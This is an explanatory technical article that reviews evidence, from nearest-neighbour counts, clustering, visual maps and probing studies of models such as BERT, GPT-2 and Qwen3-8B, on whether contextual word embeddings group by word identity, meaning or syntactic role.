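# Do contextual word embeddings encode word meaning or syntax? The evidence from clustering, nearest neighbours and probes

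## Contextual embeddings and the three things they might encode

A contextual word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word in a text. The same word gets a different vector in each sentence because the model also uses the surrounding words. Each vector can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the words in a text become a set of points, some closer together than others. Researchers have disagreed about what this closeness reflects since 2018, when the models ELMo and BERT brought such vectors into wide use.

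Two embeddings might lie close together because they represent the same word, words with similar meanings, or words with the same grammatical role in their sentences. These similarities tend to occur together in ordinary text, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell which one explains the closeness. For example, two occurrences of "Tuesday" share a spelling, a meaning and often a grammatical role.

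### How a model computes an embedding

A language model cuts its text into tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a token as a word or part of a word. English text mostly breaks into whole words, but the book's German example, the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, has 12 words and breaks into 27 tokens. Linguists use "token" slightly differently, to mean one occurrence of a word, and contrast it with a word type, which is a distinct spelling. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four word types, ignoring the capital letter. The two senses of "token" differ only when a model splits a word, and the researcher then has to choose which piece's vector will represent the whole word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of 25 models, uses the last piece.

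The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector for every entry in its vocabulary. This vector is the token's static embedding, so "bank" gets the same one in a sentence about mortgages as in a sentence about rivers. Some models also add a vector for the token's position in the text, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defines the input layer as the sum of the two. Llama and Qwen, two widely used families of open models, add position information after the input layer.

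After the lookup come the layers of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer changes a token's vector in two steps. The attention step gathers information from the vectors at other positions, giving some positions more weight than others, and adds the mixture to the token's own vector. A small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, write the vector after layer k as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

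hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here h′ₖ is the vector after the attention term is added, and that term draws on the vectors at other positions as well as the token's own. The result is a contextual embedding: the vector for one token, in its context, at a given layer. Each step adds to the previous vector, so the static embedding of "bank" remains a term in the sum at every layer. This is some reason to expect traces of the word itself even in late layers, though later additions can outweigh or cancel the static embedding. A token has one contextual embedding per layer (12 in the smaller BERT, 36 in Qwen3-8B), so a finding about one layer may not hold at another.

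Models differ in which tokens attention can draw on. In BERT, attention covers the whole sentence. GPT, Llama and Qwen are left-to-right models, also called causal or autoregressive. They are trained to predict the next token, so a mask blocks attention to later tokens. As a result, a token's embedding holds no information from the tokens after it, which *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) calls a "striking failure mode".

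In the sentence "The bank raised its fees", a left-to-right model computes its vector for "bank" from "The bank" alone. The vector would be the same in "The bank collapsed into the river". The vectors for "raised" and "fees" can carry information about what sort of bank it was, but that information doesn't affect the vector for "bank".

A left-to-right model computes a word's vector without seeing the words after it, but there are ways around this. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* feeds the model the same text twice and takes the vectors from the second copy, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "fees" even if "fees" comes later in the sentence. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) does the same for tasks that label each word. A simpler remedy is to put enough text before the word. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in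 *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia and cut each one off at a target noun in the fourth sentence. The cut doesn't change the noun's vector in a left-to-right model, and the three complete sentences before the noun will often make its meaning clear.

### Word, meaning and role in one example

Word identity, the simplest of the disputed properties, is the word type a token belongs to. A lexeme is the dictionary word behind several forms, so "walk" and "walked" are two word types but one lexeme. Li and Subramani use this pair to ask whether a model groups "walked" with "walk", which shares its lexeme, or with "jumped", which shares its ending and tense.

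A word sense is one of the distinct meanings of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of "mouse", which can mean a rodent or a device that moves a cursor. They also distinguish similarity of meaning from relatedness. A cup is not similar to coffee, but the two are related because they appear in the same everyday event. In a claim about embeddings, "meaning" can therefore refer to the senses of a single word, similarity between different words, or a shared topic.

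Grammar must similarly be divided into part of speech and syntactic role. Part of speech is the class of a word, such as noun or verb. Syntactic role is what a token does in the structure of its sentence, such as subject, object or modifier. A noun can fill many roles, and its role doesn't depend only on who did what. The annotation guidelines of Universal Dependencies, a project that labels grammatical structure in many languages, include the example "Clinton defeated Dole", where the subject is Clinton. In "Dole was defeated by Clinton", the subject is Dole, although he loses in both sentences.

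We can distinguish the three hypotheses by using "bank" in "The bank raised its fees" as the query and finding which of three other tokens has the closest embedding.

| Candidate | What it shares with the query | Hypothesis that predicts it as the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" in "She sat on the bank" | the word type only | word identity |
| "lender" in "She owed money to the lender" | a similar meaning only | meaning |
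| "storm" in "The storm raised the waves" | the role of subject only | syntactic role |

All four tokens are nouns, so part of speech does not distinguish them. A candidate such as "bank" in "The bank cut its rates" would be useless because it shares the query's word, sense and role, so all three hypotheses predict that it will be close. Many neighbours in real text are similarly uninformative.

The example is harder to interpret in a left-to-right model, which computes the vector for "bank" from "The bank" alone. Those two words don't distinguish the financial sense from the river sense, although one may be more common in the training text. They don't determine the word's grammatical role either. "The bank robber fled" begins the same way, so the model computes an identical vector for "bank" there, even though the word only modifies "robber". "Storm" also follows the same word as the query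 and stands in the same position, so the two vectors might be close for that reason, without any analysis of the sentence. BERT has access to both full sentences, but both contain "raised", which might also make the vectors similar. A serious test would need many sentences with different surrounding words, plus earlier text for a left-to-right model.

### Distances, maps and probes

"Close" needs a measure. Two are common. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, and cosine similarity compares only the directions in which two vectors point:

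d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, as high as it goes, although they lie a distance of 5 apart.

Cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the vectors of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. If that average were 0.99, two occurrences of "bank" with a similarity of 0.95 would be less alike than an average pair of random words.

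The most direct test is to list a token's nearest neighbours, the k closest embeddings in a sample under the chosen measure, and count how many share a given property. Osman and colleagues count the "same-word fraction", the proportion of neighbours that belong to the same word type. This count isn't useful for static embeddings, because a static model has only one vector per word and a word's neighbours are always other words. Jurafsky and Martin show that the neighbours of "sweet" in a static model include "honey", "candy" and "chocolate", which looks like an arrangement by meaning. In a contextual model, each occurrence of "sweet" has its own embedding, so other occurrences of "sweet" can take the place of these words among the k nearest neighbours.

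Clustering divides the whole sample into groups. The common k-means method starts with k centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until little changes. The algorithm uses no labels, so a person must then examine each group to decide what its members have in common. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) did this by hand for a model's word vectors. Some groups contained only adjectives or only verbs, and others contained words ending in "-ing" or "-ed".

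t-SNE and UMAP are methods for drawing such a space on a flat page. They try to keep near neighbours near, at some cost to the rest of the layout. *Visualizing BERT*, a teaching page, has a typical example. Its author ran 15,000 sentences containing the word "values" through BERT and mapped the vectors from the final layer. Verbal uses gather in one corner, values in the sense of principles lie in another area, and mathematical values in a third, with a small island for the phrase "production values". It is a striking picture, but it can't settle the question. Every point is the word "values", so the map cannot show whether word identity would have outweighed sense had other words been present. The verbal uses differ from the rest in meaning as well as in grammar, and either difference might have put them in their corner.

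Probes work differently. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from embeddings, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The usual kind is linear:

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the embedding, and A and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. The score for each possible answer, such as "subject" or "not subject", is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, with the weights taken from one row of A. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe does well on tokens outside its training data, the property can be recovered from the vectors.

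A probe could label parts of speech correctly without using any grammatical information in the embedding. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates this with the word "walk". A probe could learn to recognise the vectors of "walk" and answer "verb" every time, and it would score well on most text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on this. A control task has the same set of possible answers as the real task, but the researcher draws a random answer for each word type and then keeps it fixed. If "bank" happens to draw "adverb", then "adverb" is the correct answer for every occurrence of "bank", in any sentence. A probe can only succeed by identifying the word from its vector and memorising the arbitrary label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

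selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe, which can learn more complicated rules, got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP could have reached much of its score by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task built from random labels looks little like natural language.

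To assign arbitrary labels to words, a probe must tell the words apart, so the 71.2% accuracy is evidence that a good deal of word identity is linearly recoverable from ELMo's vectors.

### Dominating, readable and used

"Embeddings encode syntax" can mean at least three things. It can mean that syntax accounts for most of the differences between vectors, so that words with similar syntactic roles are neighbours and cluster together. It can mean that a probe can recover syntax from the vectors. Or it can mean that the model uses syntax, so that changing the syntactic information in a vector would change the model's output. Much of the apparent disagreement about embeddings comes from comparing a claim of one kind with evidence of another.

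A toy example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that an embedding had just two numbers. The first is 10 for "bank" and −10 for "storm". The second is 1 if the token is the subject of its sentence and −1 if it is not. Four tokens then have these vectors:

- "bank" in "The bank raised its fees": (10, 1)
- "bank" in "She sat on the bank": (10, −1)
- "storm" in "The storm raised the waves": (−10, 1)
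- "storm" in "She drove into the storm": (−10, −1)

Both coordinates average zero, so the variance of each is the average of its squares, which is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. Word identity therefore accounts for about 99% of the total variance and role for about 1%. The query lies at a distance of 2 from the other "bank" and 20 from the other subject, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and −0.98. Any sensible clustering into two groups would separate the banks from the storms. Yet a linear probe that uses only the sign of the second coordinate gets the role right every time.

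Trained networks can be lopsided in much the same way. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros to give two answers. The easy one was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, including on strings it had not met in training. To measure how strongly each feature figured in the network's internal vectors, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the vectors from the feature, and took the share of the variance it explained:

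R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later essay on the same work, reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%. It also plots the vectors along the two directions of greatest variance. The points form two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature is barely visible. Anyone with only the plot would conclude that the network computed one feature, when it computed and output both.

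The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature beforehand, the gap narrowed but did not close. Language models may have a similar bias, though the parallel is loose. A model gets word identity directly from the lookup table but has to work out syntactic role from several words. If the same bias holds, word identity would take up more of the variance than syntactic role, even where both mattered equally to the model's predictions.

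A high probe score does not reveal such an imbalance. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ordinary probes partly because they don't directly compare how much different features contribute. It instead tries to reconstruct the embedding from features such as syntax and vocabulary.

Use is a separate matter again, and testing it requires an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, removes the information a probe found and then checks the model's behaviour. If w is the direction along which the probe reads the property, the altered vector in the version that Barez and colleagues give is

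h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the toy example, w is (0, 1), and removing the role turns (10, 1) into (10, 0). Suppose two models share these embeddings, but the next step in one depends only on the second number and the next step in the other only on the first. Removing the role would disrupt only the model that uses the second number, although every map, neighbour list and probe score would have been the same for both. But Barez and colleagues point out that a real network may have been using a property even if removing it doesn't change the network's behaviour, because the network can hold the same information in more than one place.

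## The case that embeddings group by word identity

The most direct evidence that a token's nearest neighbours are other occurrences of the same word comes from an August 2026 study of Qwen3-8B, an open left-to-right model. Osman and colleagues took samples of 10,000 noun tokens from Wikipedia and recorded each token's vector at every layer. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a noun's closest neighbours were the same noun in other passages. By the last layers, the share fell to 0.2–0.4 in the samples with the largest number of different nouns, which is still hundreds of times the share expected by chance.

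Each of the eleven samples holds 10,000 tokens, but the number of different nouns ranges from one to 10,000. One sample has 25 nouns with 400 tokens each, another has 1,000 with ten each, and another has 5,000 with two each. Tokens of the same noun follow different passages, so two tokens of "harbour" can't be close merely because the model read the same text before both.

Osman and colleagues set the number of neighbours, k, to m − 1, where m is the number of tokens per noun in the sample, so k equals the number of other tokens of the same noun. For a "harbour" query, a same-word fraction of 1 then means that every other "harbour" lies closer to it than any other noun does. In the sample with 5,000 nouns, k is 1, so a fraction of 1 requires the only other "harbour" to lie closer than 9,998 tokens of other nouns. If word type made no difference, the expected fraction would be about 1/n for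 n nouns, or 0.0002 here.

This result is stronger evidence in the middle layers than in the early ones. All tokens of a word enter Qwen3 with the same vector, so it would be odd if they had scattered after a layer or two. By the middle layers, attention has repeatedly added information from three different sentences of context, and the tokens of a noun still lie together.

However, the count doesn't fully separate word identity from meaning, because two tokens of "harbour" nearly always share a meaning as well as a spelling. A sample of 5,000 nouns is a better test than a sample of 25 because it is bound to contain some near-synonyms, but no other noun means exactly what "harbour" means. Embeddings grouped by fine differences in meaning could therefore produce much the same fractions.

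### A ceiling on same-word neighbours

A same-word fraction is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have gone. Suppose that a sample holds n word types with m tokens each. A query token has m − 1 companions of its own type, so among its k nearest neighbours the same-word fraction cannot exceed (m − 1)/k. Osman and colleagues write the rule the other way round, as the smallest share of neighbours that must come from other words:

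ρ_min = max(0, 1 − (m − 1)/k)

In a dataset of 100 nouns with 100 tokens each, every token has 99 others of the same noun. At k = 50, all 50 neighbours can be the same noun, so ρ_min is 0. At k = 200, at least 101 of the neighbours must be other nouns, so ρ_min is 1 − 99/200 = 0.505. Embeddings grouped perfectly by word would therefore score 1 at k = 50 but only 0.495 at k = 200. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that word identity explains half of the arrangement, even though 0.495 is the highest score possible at k = 200.

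Osman and colleagues needed the rule because their main subject is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. They estimate it from the distances to a point's (k/2)-th and k-th nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows like r to the power d. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore stretches the distance by about

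r_k / r_{k/2} ≈ 2^(1/d)

A ratio near 2 indicates a line, and a ratio near 1 indicates many dimensions.

If tokens of the same word form a cloud, this estimate should behave differently once k reaches m, because the k-th neighbour then has to lie outside the cloud. Once k reaches 2m, both neighbours lie outside it. Osman and colleagues found the change at the predicted point for six values of k between 16 and 512. They also found it there in seven other models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. They don't report same-word fractions for those seven, but a change at k = m has no obvious explanation unless tokens of one word lie together, so this is good indirect evidence that Qwen3-8B is not a special case. A sample that also included verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper names showed the same change.

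In a simple comparison of 10,000 tokens per class at k = 128, nouns also had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. This isn't good evidence of a difference in grammar or variety of meaning, because the two samples repeated words at very different rates. The noun sample contained over 2,600 word types, averaging fewer than four tokens each, while the preposition sample contained only about 43, averaging more than 230. By the counting rule, about 98% of a typical noun's neighbours had to be other nouns, while a typical preposition's neighbours could all be that same preposition. The noun figure therefore described the layout of a whole vocabulary, while the preposition figure mostly described the spread of single words.

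When Osman and colleagues then matched the classes, with 25 types in each and 400 tokens per type, the order reversed and prepositions had the higher dimension. This result concerns dimension, not the share of same-word neighbours, but differences in word frequency can distort both measures. English has few prepositions and they occur constantly, so in any sample of ordinary text, a token of "of" has far more possible same-word neighbours than a token of "harbour".

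### How alike two occurrences of a word are

Osman and colleagues had a reason to expect clouds of same-word tokens. In 2019, Ethayarajh had compared occurrences of the same word in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, using sentences from a set of tests of sentence similarity. The measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a word's occurrences. If x₁ to x_c are the vectors of word w in c different contexts, then

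SelfSim(w) = average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i ≠ j

A model that ignored context would score 1. To correct for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracted a baseline, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens at the same layer:

SelfSim*(w) = SelfSim(w) − average cosine of random tokens

In GPT-2, the baseline is roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, so subtracting it would reduce a raw self-similarity of 0.7 to 0.1. After this correction, self-similarity was lower in higher layers in all three models and close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Two occurrences of the same word were still more alike on average than two different words.

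The correction changes how strong the grouping appears but not which neighbours are nearest, because subtracting 0.6 from every cosine similarity leaves their ranking unchanged. A more serious problem is that a higher average similarity for same-word pairs doesn't guarantee that a token's nearest neighbours are the same word. A large sample contains thousands of tokens of other words, and some of them may be closer. The direct count of nearest neighbours in Qwen3-8B therefore adds evidence beyond Ethayarajh's averages.

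Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they hardly have multiple senses the way "bank" does. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts, more than its number of meanings, makes its vectors vary. This fits well with the high dimension of prepositions in the matched samples from Qwen3-8B. Each preposition's vectors vary more among themselves, whatever may separate them from the vectors of other words.

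Ethayarajh's best-known result looks like a flat contradiction of the case for word identity. On average, a static embedding can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings, in every layer of all three models. The calculation puts the vectors for all occurrences of one word into a matrix and asks how much of their variation lies along the single best direction:

MEV(w) = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

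Here MEV is maximum explainable variance, and the σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along successive perpendicular directions. Ethayarajh again subtracted a baseline computed from random words. This correction matters most for GPT-2, where the raw MEV is around 30% in most layers.

This calculation uses only occurrences of the same word. It measures how much occurrences of "bank" differ among themselves, while a nearest-neighbour search tests whether they are closer to each other than to "storm". Suppose that any two occurrences of "bank" had a cosine similarity of only 0.04, and that "bank" had a similarity of 0 to every other word. With many occurrences, one direction would account for about 4% of the variation in the "bank" vectors, so a single static vector would be a very poor substitute for them. Yet every nearest neighbour of a "bank" would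 be another "bank". The under-5% result shows that context changes a word's vector a great deal and in many directions. It does not measure the share of all variation that word identity explains, which also depends on how far apart different words are.

### Recovering the word with a probe

Li and Subramani used probes instead of distances. At each layer of 25 models, they trained one probe to predict a word's lexeme and another to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The texts were in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At the start of the network, a linear probe's accuracy on English lexemes was 83% to 98%, depending on the model. At the last layer, it was 31% to 79%. Accuracy on inflection stayed between about 90% and 98% throughout. Li and Subramani suggest that as a word's vector takes in more context, models keep the grammatical information in the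 word's form but less information about its identity.

They acknowledge that the two tasks are not equally hard. Their English data contains 7,848 lexemes and only eight kinds of inflection, and rare words account for most of the errors. The steep fall they report for Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, depends on the type of probe. Only MLP probes end near 0.25, while the linear probes end between 0.61 and 0.80.

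The selectivity results are more puzzling. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control task that assigns each word form a random label. It was close to zero for lexemes across depths and languages (−0.01 to 0.18 for the English linear probes), but mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. The researchers infer that the high accuracy on lexemes in early layers is "mostly driven by surface correlations" and does not reflect real lexical structure in the vectors.

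As evidence about word identity, this inference fails, because success on the control task is itself a sign that the vector identifies the word. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control scores for the English linear probes:

| Model | Lexeme, start | Random labels, start | Lexeme, last layer | Random labels, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0% | 98.2% | 77.2% | 63.1% |
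| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.2% | 78.1% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| BERT-Base | 85.8% | 76.4% | 50.7% | 40.6% |

At the start of Pythia-6.9B, lexeme selectivity is −0.002, and the vectors identify the word almost perfectly. Selectivity would also be about zero if the vectors held no trace of the word, because the probe would then fail at both tasks. A score near zero therefore doesn't show whether the vectors identify the word.

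The Chinese data is an extreme example, with 11,184 lexemes for 11,237 word forms. A lexeme label is therefore little more than another arbitrary label for a form, which makes the real task almost the same as the control. Linear selectivity is about zero at every depth, while accuracy on lexemes is between 67% and 98%.

Li and Subramani are right in a narrower sense. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt that the vectors go beyond recognising "walk" and "walked" as separate forms and group them under one dictionary word, or lexeme. But this doesn't count against the word-identity hypothesis, which is about word types, not lexemes.

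The control scores support the claim that identity fades. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on random labels drops from 98% to 63%. The number of possible labels can't fully explain this, because accuracy drops similarly in the inflection control, which has only as many labels as there are inflections. In that control, accuracy falls from 93% to 47%, while accuracy on the real inflections never goes below 94%.

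Even these scores understate how much information about word identity the vectors contain. On the same control task, a linear probe on BERT-Base scores only 59% at the start of the network, where a vector contains little besides the word and its position. BERT-Base has 768 numbers per vector, compared with 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, and a narrower vector gives a linear probe less room to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels. A low score alone is therefore not evidence that the word's identity has been lost, although a fall in score within one model is informative.

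The pattern is different for words that a model splits into pieces. In Russian, the linear probe for Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified only 32% of lexemes at the start of the model but 96% a quarter of the way through its layers. Li and Subramani use the vector of a word's last piece, which at the input contains no information about the earlier pieces. Accuracy is probably low at first because attention has to add that information before the vector can represent the whole word.

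Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied words split into several tokens in two Llama models. Llama 2 7B, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They found that in the early layers, the last token's vector rapidly loses information about that token and the ones before it. The same happens in names such as "Neil Young". This is an exception to the rule that early layers preserve the identity of the input token, but they may still preserve the identity of the whole word. The Russian figures suggest that a model can build up a representation of the word while it discards the pieces, though they come from a different model and language.

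### What the model has to predict

Whether identity fades seems to depend on the training task. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks. The first model predicted the next word from left to right, the second was a masked model that filled in hidden or replaced words, as BERT does, and the third translated English into German. In the translation model, they examined the encoder, which reads the English. All three models had the same architecture, data and starting weights, so differences between them should come from the task.

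Their neighbour test is stricter than the count in Qwen3-8B in one respect, because it uses competing words that resemble the target. For each of 100 common words, they collected 1,000 occurrences of the word and 9,000 occurrences of the ten words closest to it in the model's input table, which the model was most likely to confuse with it. For "is", these include "are", "was" and "were". They then measured what percentage of each token's nearest neighbours were the same word, where chance would give about 10%. A high score is harder to attribute to meaning or grammar, since the competing words are similar to the target in both.

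The percentage of same-word neighbours fell from layer to layer in the left-to-right model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top layers.

A separate estimate gave nearly the same three curves. Voita and colleagues took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted their vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means, and calculated how much a cluster reveals about the word:

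I(word; cluster) = H(word) − H(word | cluster)

H(word) is the uncertainty about which word a token is, and H(word | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains once its cluster is known. If every cluster contained just one word, no uncertainty would remain, and the mutual information, I, would be as high as possible. I would be zero if the clusters mixed words at random.

These curves fit the three tasks. A left-to-right model uses the top vector of "bank" to predict the word after it, and once it has extracted what "bank" implies about that next word, the exact word is of little further use. A masked model has to output the word at the current position. Its lower layers gather information from the context, which blurs the word, and the layers near the top then select a particular word. The translation encoder doesn't predict anything itself, but the part of the system that writes the German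 needs information about which English words it is translating.

To test the account of the masked model, Voita and colleagues looked at tokens they had replaced with a random word, so that the input word differed from the correct one. Information about the input word fell with depth, while information about the correct word rose. The recovery in this model's top layers therefore comes partly from predicting the correct word, not only from retaining more information about the input word.

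Two sets of t-SNE plots illustrate the process. The first shows occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" at successive layers. As the layers go up, the four words mix in the left-to-right and translation models but separate in the masked model. The masked tokens form a separate cluster in the first layer, because that layer doesn't yet encode which word belongs there, and they join the appropriate words in higher layers. The main reason to trust the plots is that they agree with the neighbour percentages.

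The other set of plots contains only occurrences of "is", coloured by grammatical category. The categories come from combinatory categorial grammar, which labels a word by what it combines with on its left and right, so the "is" in "is a bank" has a different label from the "is" in "is falling". Across the layers, the points rearrange according to these labels. This is evidence that grammar helps organise the vectors within a single word's cloud. But like the map of "values", these plots contain only one word, so they can't show whether grammar outweighs word identity.

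### The last layers

The main objection to the case for word identity is that it describes the model's early layers. In later layers, as a left-to-right model turns to predicting the next word, tokens with similar continuations should get more similar embeddings, whatever words they are. "Bank" and "storm" at the end of a sentence are both followed by a full stop, while "bank" in "bank robber" is followed by "robber". Voita and colleagues found direct evidence of this shift. In the upper layers of their left-to-right model, a token's nearest neighbours became less likely to have the same preceding word and more likely to have the same following word.

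Training seems to make lexemes harder to recover from a model's embeddings. When Li and Subramani probed saved versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on lexemes was highest early in training and then declined.

The objection is at least partly right about the last layers, so any claim about "the embeddings" of a left-to-right model has to specify the layer. But embeddings in those layers still group partly by word identity. In the sample of 2,500 nouns from Qwen3-8B, each noun appears four times, so a same-word fraction of 0.3 would mean that about one of a token's three nearest neighbours, out of 9,999 candidates, is the same noun. Osman and colleagues say that the reasons for the decline in same-word neighbours are "not fully understood". They counted only same-word neighbours, so their data don't show what the other 60% to 80% of neighbours have in common with the query. A shared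 next word is the obvious candidate, but the evidence for it comes from a much smaller model.

A change in a token's neighbours also doesn't mean that the vector has lost the word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, passed 408 examples through BERT and tried to match each contextual embedding to the input vector it came from. Choosing the nearest input vector in the same example worked well up to layer 4, then steadily less well. When they first applied a linear map trained to undo BERT's changes, they recovered 93% of tokens even at the last layer. This task is much easier than picking a word out of a whole vocabulary, because an example has only 58 tokens on average. The input vectors also include position, which may help with the matching. Still, the gap between the two methods shows that a linear map can recover a token's identity even when its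 nearest neighbours no longer reveal it.

Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much each input token contributes to a given embedding by calculating how sensitive the embedding is to small changes in each input. A token's own input accounted for a median of 31% of the total after the first layer and 11% after the last. Even after the last layer, a token's own input was the largest single contributor for about 70% of tokens.

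*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that, in left-to-right models under standard conditions, two different input texts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two texts with the same vector. If the preceding text is known, a token can therefore be identified from its vector by running the model on every candidate token and seeing which one reproduces the vector. This rules out the idea that the late layers have erased the word, but it doesn't show that embeddings group by word, because the differences between vectors may be far too small to affect which neighbours are nearest.

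BERT is harder to fit into this account. It is a masked model, so the recovery that Voita and colleagues observed should appear in its top layers. But Li and Subramani find no recovery in BERT-Base, where accuracy on lexemes falls at every depth they list, from 86% to 51%. Brunner and colleagues also find that identity weakens towards the top, with a sudden change at layer 12. They suspect the cause is BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another, which the small masked model was not trained on. But the studies also differ in model size and in how they measure identity, and none of their experiments separates these explanations.

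## The case that embeddings group by meaning

"Embeddings group by meaning" can mean two things. One is that occurrences of a single word separate by sense, so that "bank" in financial contexts lies apart from "bank" in river contexts. The other is that different words with similar meanings lie close together, so that "bank" in a sentence about fees is near "lender". The evidence for separation by sense is much stronger, and it is consistent with the findings on word identity. The tokens of "bank" can form one cluster with a financial part and a river part, while every token's nearest neighbours are still other tokens of "bank". Grouping across words competes with word identity, because "lender" can only become a near neighbour of "bank" by displacing another token of "bank".

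### Senses of one word

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that retrieves 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word, computes the word's vector in each sentence with BERT-base, and plots the vectors with UMAP. In the plot for "die", the points form three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the points are roughly ordered by the number of people who die.

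UMAP can exaggerate gaps between clusters, so the researchers also measured how well the original vectors separate senses. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators labelled words with senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. For each sense s of a word, they averaged the vectors of its n labelled occurrences into a centroid:

c_s = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

A new occurrence then received the sense with the nearest centroid. If a word was missing from the training texts, the method fell back on its commonest sense. The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the method's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the right answers that it finds):

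F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BERT scored 71.1, and ELMo had scored 70.1 with the same procedure. Always choosing the most common sense, which ignores the sentence, scored 64.8. BERT's gain of about six points over that baseline is real but modest, given how tidy the maps are. BERT's score increased with every layer.

Like a map of a single word's embeddings, this method compares only senses of the same word, so it is evidence only about how that word's embeddings are arranged.

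Coenen and colleagues also tested whether sense information fits into fewer dimensions. They trained a matrix to shorten BERT's 768-number vectors while making occurrences with the same sense more similar than occurrences with different senses. They then repeated the labelling with these shorter vectors, and again with vectors shortened by a random matrix.

| Numbers kept | Learned projection | Random projection |
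|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| 128 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 61.0% |

The learned projection to 128 numbers lowers the score very little, and the researchers suggest that sense may occupy a lower-dimensional part of the space. But a random projection to 128 numbers loses only about one point. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so most of the 71.2% would remain after any reasonable compression. The learned projection's advantage is clearer at 16 numbers, where it leads by 4.3 points but barely beats guessing each word's most common sense.

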